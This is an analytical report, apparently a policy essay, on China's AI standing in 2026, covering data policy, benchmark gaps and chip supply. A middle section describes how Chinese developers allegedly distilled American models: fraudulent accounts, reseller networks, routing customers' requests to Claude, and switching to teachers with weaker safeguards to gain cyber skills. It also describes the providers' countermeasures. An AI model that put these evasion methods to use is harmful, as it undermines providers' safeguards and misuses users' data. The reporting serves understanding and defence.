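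An AI agent that fixes a software fault reads the code, forms a plan, runs tests and tries again when they fail. 祁 argues that a record of these steps is now more useful for training than the finished code. The strongest agents produce the best records, and those agents are American. Chinese developers seem to know this. SenseTime made its name in facial recognition, the industry that police video helped. It has since bought transcripts of other people's Claude sessions from data vendors and trained on them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

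### Can the state unlock its own records?

China's government has spent years trying to get its own agencies to share their data. The State Council named data a "factor of production" in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, but ministries and cities mostly kept their records to themselves. This is probably because an official who releases a dataset takes the blame if it leaks and gets little credit if a company profits from it.

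The government responded with new property rules and a new agency. In 2022 it separated the ownership of public data from the right to process it and the right to sell products made from it, so that a company could earn money from hospital or traffic records without owning them. The National Data Administration opened in October 2023. Jernite and colleagues describe how, starting in September 2024, official policy moved from publishing data for transparency to licensing specialised operators to manage and sell it. Commercial users now pay a fee, while use for the public benefit is free. A national platform for registering public datasets began trial operation in March 2025. Local governments still decide which data to share first and choose fees below a ceiling set by the central government.

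The agency's "Data Elements X" plan called for more than 300 model applications in 12 sectors by the end of 2026. Liu Liehong, the agency's head, said in August 2025 that China had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets totaling over 400 petabytes.

That total is hard to interpret. A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which take up roughly 60 terabytes. The total of 400 petabytes is more than 6,000 times as much, so most of it must be video, images, sensor readings or duplicates. It also measures how much data agencies and companies have assembled, not whether the data improved any models. The data programme has produced a registry, pricing rules and many datasets, which could well help with models for hospitals, weather or transport, but there is little sign that they have helped the leading language models.

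China is also trying to attract data from abroad. Under rules from 2024, foreign data can pass through Chinese data centres for processing without the usual export checks, provided it contains no Chinese personal information or "important data".

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student to predict the good ones word by word. A company that distils its own model can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carries more information than the text alone. A rival normally sees only the text, but it can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

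Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on training AI with American models' outputs (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused many times. Another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on American models' outputs (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

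Distillation works best for skills that are visible in a model's written answers, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning in steps. It doesn't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model's developer still needs chips to train and run it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

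It is less clear whether a student model can learn skills that its teacher refuses to show. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is the reason, because Claude blocks advanced cyberattack requests and a dataset of its answers would contain few examples. But Anthropic found that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers barely touch on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps there too. Both could be true if blocking reduces the transfer of skills without preventing it.

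### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In June it accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The counts that Anthropic published in September were far larger:

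| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

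Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that run thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training.

Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic is a competitor that also campaigns for export controls. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Z.ai, for instance, used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But Anthropic describes detailed evidence, including account records that match named researchers, and the US government has made similar accusations.

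Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, Anthropic's best public model. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called this practice, known as distillation, the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

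Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out later, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the error is a reason for caution about the rest of the list.

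The accused companies have mostly not replied in public. DeepSeek did answer an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the web pages used to train its base model may have contained AI-written text. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

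The main dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and model design. Jernite and colleagues were more dismissive, and pointed out that DeepSeek's use of Claude was minimal by Anthropic's own count.

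That was a fair reading of the February figure. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, over five times the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic had reported. But that reading doesn't hold for 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. The accusations therefore explain little about DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but probably much more about how Chinese developers kept up in coding and agent work in 2026. They also weaken Lee's argument, since companies with the best data in the world would not need to go to such lengths to get a competitor's.

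### Attempts to stop distillation

The companies have done more than the government so far. Anthropic now looks for whole reseller networks rather than single accounts, requires proof of identity from suspicious customers, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The three security agencies advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but this could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

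As of mid-October 2026, Washington had not put any developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress a month later, when Hansen urged its passage (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). The Republican chairs of two House committees also recommended penalizing illicit extraction in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

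The technical defences seem to have had some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation was important to at least one leading developer. The evidence is thin, though, and Z.ai did release a smaller model that month.

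Blocking access to one teacher model also leads developers to switch to another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot did this after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Z.ai had similarly given up on Fable when it was seeking cyber skills, and switched to two models whose safeguards it considered weaker. The defences will therefore work much better if all the leading American developers adopt them. Even then, they would probably only delay a determined rival, who can still buy transcripts from resellers.

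### OECD limits on sending data to China

The United States has the most specific rules. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has barred Americans from selling sensitive personal data in bulk to buyers in China and five other countries, and has set security conditions on related vendor, employment and investment deals. Data counts as bulk if it includes genomic data on more than 100 people, fingerprints or face scans of more than 1,000, or health or financial records of more than 10,000. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to companies under Chinese control.

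Under the EU's general rule, which also covers China, personal data may leave the EU only if it keeps an equivalent level of protection. The European Commission has never recognised China as providing that protection, so companies have to show it themselves. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly for failing to show it for European users' data that staff in China could access remotely. TikTok appealed. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad, including to China, without their consent.

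These rules protect privacy and make espionage harder, but they do little to slow Chinese language models, which learn mostly from public web pages, code and other models' answers. They also leave a gap for AI agents, because users can give their data directly to a Chinese model without anyone selling a database. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved sessions from foreign users who had reached its models through popular routing services, then ran them through Claude to make training data. Those sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people in at least a dozen languages.

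## How far are China's AI systems from the best in the world?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models by public release date. During the year, analysts' estimates ranged from a few weeks to eight months. Some analysts gave the gap as a percentage instead, in one case only 2.7%. The estimates differ mainly because analysts used different tests and units.

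### From test scores to months of lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model, on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that testers can check.

CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty, and 0% as ability falls further below it. Software then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the models' actual results.

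A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). The difficulty δ cancels out when two models' odds on the same task are divided, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that each extra 200 points triples the odds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and if V4 solves it only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a much larger gap in success rates on hard tasks than on easy ones.

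These figures are predictions from a simple formula that assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The twelvefold figure is a useful summary, but nobody observed it directly. On most of the nine benchmarks, the two models' overall odds differed by a factor of five or less, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can, which pulls the averages together.

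To convert points into months, CAISI plots each country's best models by score and release date and fits a line through each set. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which came to about eight months. As a rough check, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025. Over those months the best American score rose by about 460 points, or nearly 60 a month. If American models had improved twice as fast, the same 460 points would have meant a lag of only four months.

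CAISI isn't neutral. When it published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates" (CAISI). But CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which it wouldn't have stressed if it only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

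### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, similarly combines many benchmarks into one scale, but it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That comparison covers models only up to December 2025. Epoch AI has a newer estimate that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026. This is only a rough guide to China's lag, since some strong Chinese models are closed.

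Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, its estimate had fallen to about 3% (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

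The most careful estimate of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lags behind the US frontier comes from a pseudonymous newsletter writer, scaling01 (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's scale.

| Source | Period | Basis | Gap |
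|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them unseen | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Benchmark scores | 6% |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Epoch's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | Benchmark scores | About 3% |

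### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from **which tests the developers have seen**. Public benchmarks are on the web, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's list the lag was eight months.

| Benchmark | Seen or unseen | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
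|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | Unseen | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly unseen | 79% | 46% |

Difficulty explains some of this pattern, because two models that both score above 90% must be within 10 points of each other. But it does not explain the results on the two software tests. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both, while V4 scored 30 points lower on PortBench, which it could not have seen, than on the public test. PortBench may test a skill that V4 lacks, but it seems at least as likely that V4 had already seen the public test.

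Exposure of this kind can distort the measured gaps between models even when it leaves their ranking roughly right. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The order of the models hardly changed, but the spacing between them did. This makes it harder to measure how far behind China is.

Percentage gaps between ratings also mean very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stanford used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. That is a small lead, since under the usual formula for such ratings users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though the models had not changed.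 By the same arithmetic, CAISI's 460 points would be a gap of 37%.

Votes are also an imprecise way to compare strong models, since most people's questions are too easy to separate them. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site. The gap of 2.6% was almost the same as in March. But Arena gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 the same rating as Opus 4.6, which was nine months older, and placed Kimi K3.1 Pro below its predecessor, Kimi K3, even though it was an improved model. On the Artificial Analysis index, which uses much harder tasks, Fable 5.2 ranks first.

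**Price** matters because a buyer might care more about value for money than about having the best model. In July, Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, against $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). By December, this advantage had mostly disappeared among the top models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. MiniMax's M4 did better than GLM-5.4, scoring 47 at $1.74.

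Chinese developers still charge low prices per token, but their models often use more tokens to finish a job. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* records that M4 produced about 143 million output tokens in testing, twice the median for comparable models. Comparisons of list prices therefore understate M4's relative cost.

Public comparisons also leave out **unreleased models**. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and a small group of outside partners got it in April. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos, reached the public only in June. A lag measured between public models would miss the three and a half months between staff access and public release. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know very little about them.

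scaling01 also distinguishes how long ago American models had China's current ability from how long China will need to reach America's. The second question requires a forecast. On Epoch's scale, the trend in July had Chinese models matching Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14. That is roughly double the lag that scaling01 calculated by looking backward.

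### From Kimi K3 to the new index

At the start of the year, China's AI systems were close behind the best in the world. In January, Kimi K2.5 ranked fifth on the Artificial Analysis index, four points below the leader. DeepSeek V4 followed in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model, and it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the American lead was "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

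There was evidence for this view. K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects using entirely private data, with a rating of 1543 against Fable 5's 1574 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026)). Moonshot cannot have trained on those tasks, so K3's strong performance was not limited to public tests. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

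The case was weaker in other fields. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none covered cyber security or advanced mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

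Government testers then looked at cyber security. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 together, and The Decoder reported their results:

- On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 never did.
- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, the American models got through 28.5 steps on average, K3 through 17 and GLM-5.2 through 11. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American model did so six or seven times.

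The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' underlying capabilities. Ordinary customers would find a smaller difference because the public versions refuse many such requests. Cyber skill may also be unusually hard for Chinese developers to acquire through distillation. Still, K3's scores suggest a lag of more than a few weeks. The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and these results fit that estimate.

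CAISI had found the same uneven performance in Moonshot's previous generation of models. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one mathematics contest, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 solved 73.5% (CAISI).

By mid-September, Moonshot's K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, in ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). It fell partly because of these new competitors and partly because Artificial Analysis changed its index twice that month. On 4 September it added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents, and dropped a science test that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It made further changes three days later. By October K3's score was 44 (Schock, *Aufholjagd*, 2026), down from 57 in July,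 although the model itself had not become worse.

Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to a record low of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, also in September. A reader could therefore have correctly learned in the same few weeks that China was closer than ever and that its best-known model was falling in the rankings.

### How much of the widening was real?

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and ranked fourth. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index.

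| Date | Version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Early December 2026 | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4: 47 | 18 |

The models in the first two rows are the same, so the new test alone added nine points to the gap, about 60% of the total widening. The other six points came afterwards and mostly reflect new American models.

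Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough detail to trace where the nine points came from. Version 5 of the index includes FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Each makes up 15% of the index. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of very hard exam questions, makes up another 10%. Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro by about 20 points on FrontierCode 2.0, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond. If the index is a simple weighted average, these three tests account for about 10 of the 12 points between the models.

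The switch to private tests is probably only part of the explanation, since their share of the index rose only from 45% to 60%. The new tests are also harder and include more research and software work. Some Chinese models still did well on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work.

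祁 thinks the new version of the index is closer to the truth than the old one, because a model's value now depends on whether it can write complex software and work alone for long periods. That seems right for anyone worried about a strategic lead. The old index was a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness. But if replacing a few tests can change a model's score by nine points, neither version is very reliable to within a few points.

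The six later points look more reliable. In November all three leading American developers released stronger models. Fable 5.2 scored 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. The top Chinese score rose only from 46 to 47, because Artificial Analysis rescored an existing model, K3.1 Pro. MiniMax M4, released on 3 December, matched that score.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, found much the same order in its own tests of more than 30 models and agents in December. It placed Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. M4 came tenth and was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026). The institute has no obvious motive to favour American companies. It found, however, that M4 was level with leading foreign models on mathematics and science questions. On agent tasks, the same model's score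 could vary by up to 14.5 points depending on the software around it, which is a reason for caution about all rankings of agents.

Six weeks is a short period, though, and a cluster of American launches can exaggerate a trend. Chinese developers can improve quickly. M4's predecessor scored only 19 on the same index, as IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分* (2026) reported. MiniMax's head of developer relations would not promise that the next version would overtake Opus 5.5, but said it would narrow the gap.

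The gap looks smaller in months than the 18 points suggest. Artificial Analysis also tracks ability over time on one continuous scale, its Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro matched an American model that was 93 days old (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)). No Chinese model had clearly passed K3.1 Pro by early December, so the lag had grown to about four and a half months by then. CAISI's eight-month estimate is a reasonable upper figure, because a fifth of its score comes from cyber security, where Chinese models do especially badly.

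China is also being compared with very few companies. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50, only four points above K3.1 Pro. As Gul argues, China's strength is the number of developers just behind the leaders. In December, five Chinese companies held places between 12th and 17th. China is therefore unlikely to fall far behind if one company fails, but it has not yet produced a first-place model.

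### Where China leads or is level

China leads on several broader measures, including AI publications, citations, patents granted and industrial robots installed, according to Caixin's account of the Stanford index. Its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. The United States leads in high-impact patents and produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

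The papers are good evidence that China has many excellent researchers, which should help it stay near the frontier. They are weaker evidence about who has the best systems, because companies built more than 90% of notable models and the leading companies keep their most valuable methods secret. A country could publish most of the important papers and still be behind, and China seems to be in roughly that position.

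Patent counts indicate even less about how good a country's AI systems are, because a patent office can grant thousands of patents that nobody uses. The American lead in high-impact patents suggests that China's advantage is mostly in volume.

China's lead in robot installations reflects the size of its manufacturing industry and its willingness to automate. It does not show that China has better robot software today, because most factory robots repeat a fixed set of movements and need nothing like a frontier model. Robots everywhere still cope poorly with unfamiliar surroundings. Stanford's index reports a success rate of 89.4% in simulations but only 12% in real households. If they improve, China's factories and suppliers could give it a large advantage.

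Chinese developers also do very well with models that people can download or use cheaply. In late October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32 points, the highest among models with published weights but below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. In the month to early October developers used V4.1 Flash more than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that lets them switch between models, for a total of about 85 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its figures overstate China's share of the whole market. They still show that many developers choose a model that is months behind the frontier.

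## How much computing power can China get?

AI developers need compute to train a model and then to run it for users. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter the model uses on that token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek ran 2,048 Nvidia chips for almost two months to train it. These figures cover only the final run. Developers also use compute to test ideas, and a company with more chips can test more.

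Running a finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the work continues for as long as people use the model. An AI agent may read and write millions of tokens on one job, and a developer without enough chips has to ration use, raise prices or turn customers away. Memory speed matters too, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again to write each new token. A fast processor with slow memory therefore spends much of its time waiting for data.

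### Shares of the world's compute

About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). The estimate uses customs records and figures for China's own production.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. This measure can mislead because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China under American export rules, is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for serving models to users.

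ChinaTalk added up every way that Chinese companies could get chips:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

China's total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. ChinaTalk's 90% confidence range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mostly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they smuggle or rent. A colleague estimated what China's models would need for training and users, and reached nearly the same total.

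Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies much lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70%. But the 5% leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute, which is close to the 10% from customs records. The three estimates differ in what they count but otherwise mostly agree.

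Official Chinese data offer a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100s. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, reported that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) of AI compute, about 17% of the national total. That implies about 1,630 exaflops nationwide. If officials still count 16-bit operations, as they did in the 2025 data that *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites, this equals about 1.65 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure.

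An older figure of 15% for China, which still circulates, came from Epoch AI's May 2025 list of known computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that this list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Estimates built from chip sales and customs records are more complete.

### How China makes an AI chip

Huawei's Ascend line supplied more than three quarters of the computing power from Chinese-designed AI chips, by ChinaTalk's count, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu supplied most of the rest. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI. At 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

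Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its next system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system have to share links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system.

The design mostly reflects what Huawei's suppliers can make. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the processors by printing patterns on silicon wafers with light (lithography). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the densest layers in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about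 half the density of Nvidia's newest chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

Defects are also a serious problem, especially for large dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). If defects fall randomly, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to 400 in the 950. At that defect rate, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but each die would provide less computing power.

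SMIC probably has enough wafer capacity for now. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The firm calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies every month. Huawei needs only about three million dies a year to make 1.5 million chips with two dies each. But production is slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

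The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Huawei therefore relied on foreign HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

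The shortage explains why Huawei makes the 950 in two versions. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for reading prompts, which is mostly arithmetic. The 950DT has HBM for writing answers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Huawei's rivals compete for the same SMIC wafers and also need large amounts of HBM.

How much computing a chip delivers also depends on its software. On identical Nvidia hardware, one program for running models produced nearly five times as many tokens as another. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. There has been progress since. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and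 China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to test that claim. But CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia for training.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Multiplying each type by its performance gives the following:

| Chip | Memory | Number made | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
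|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
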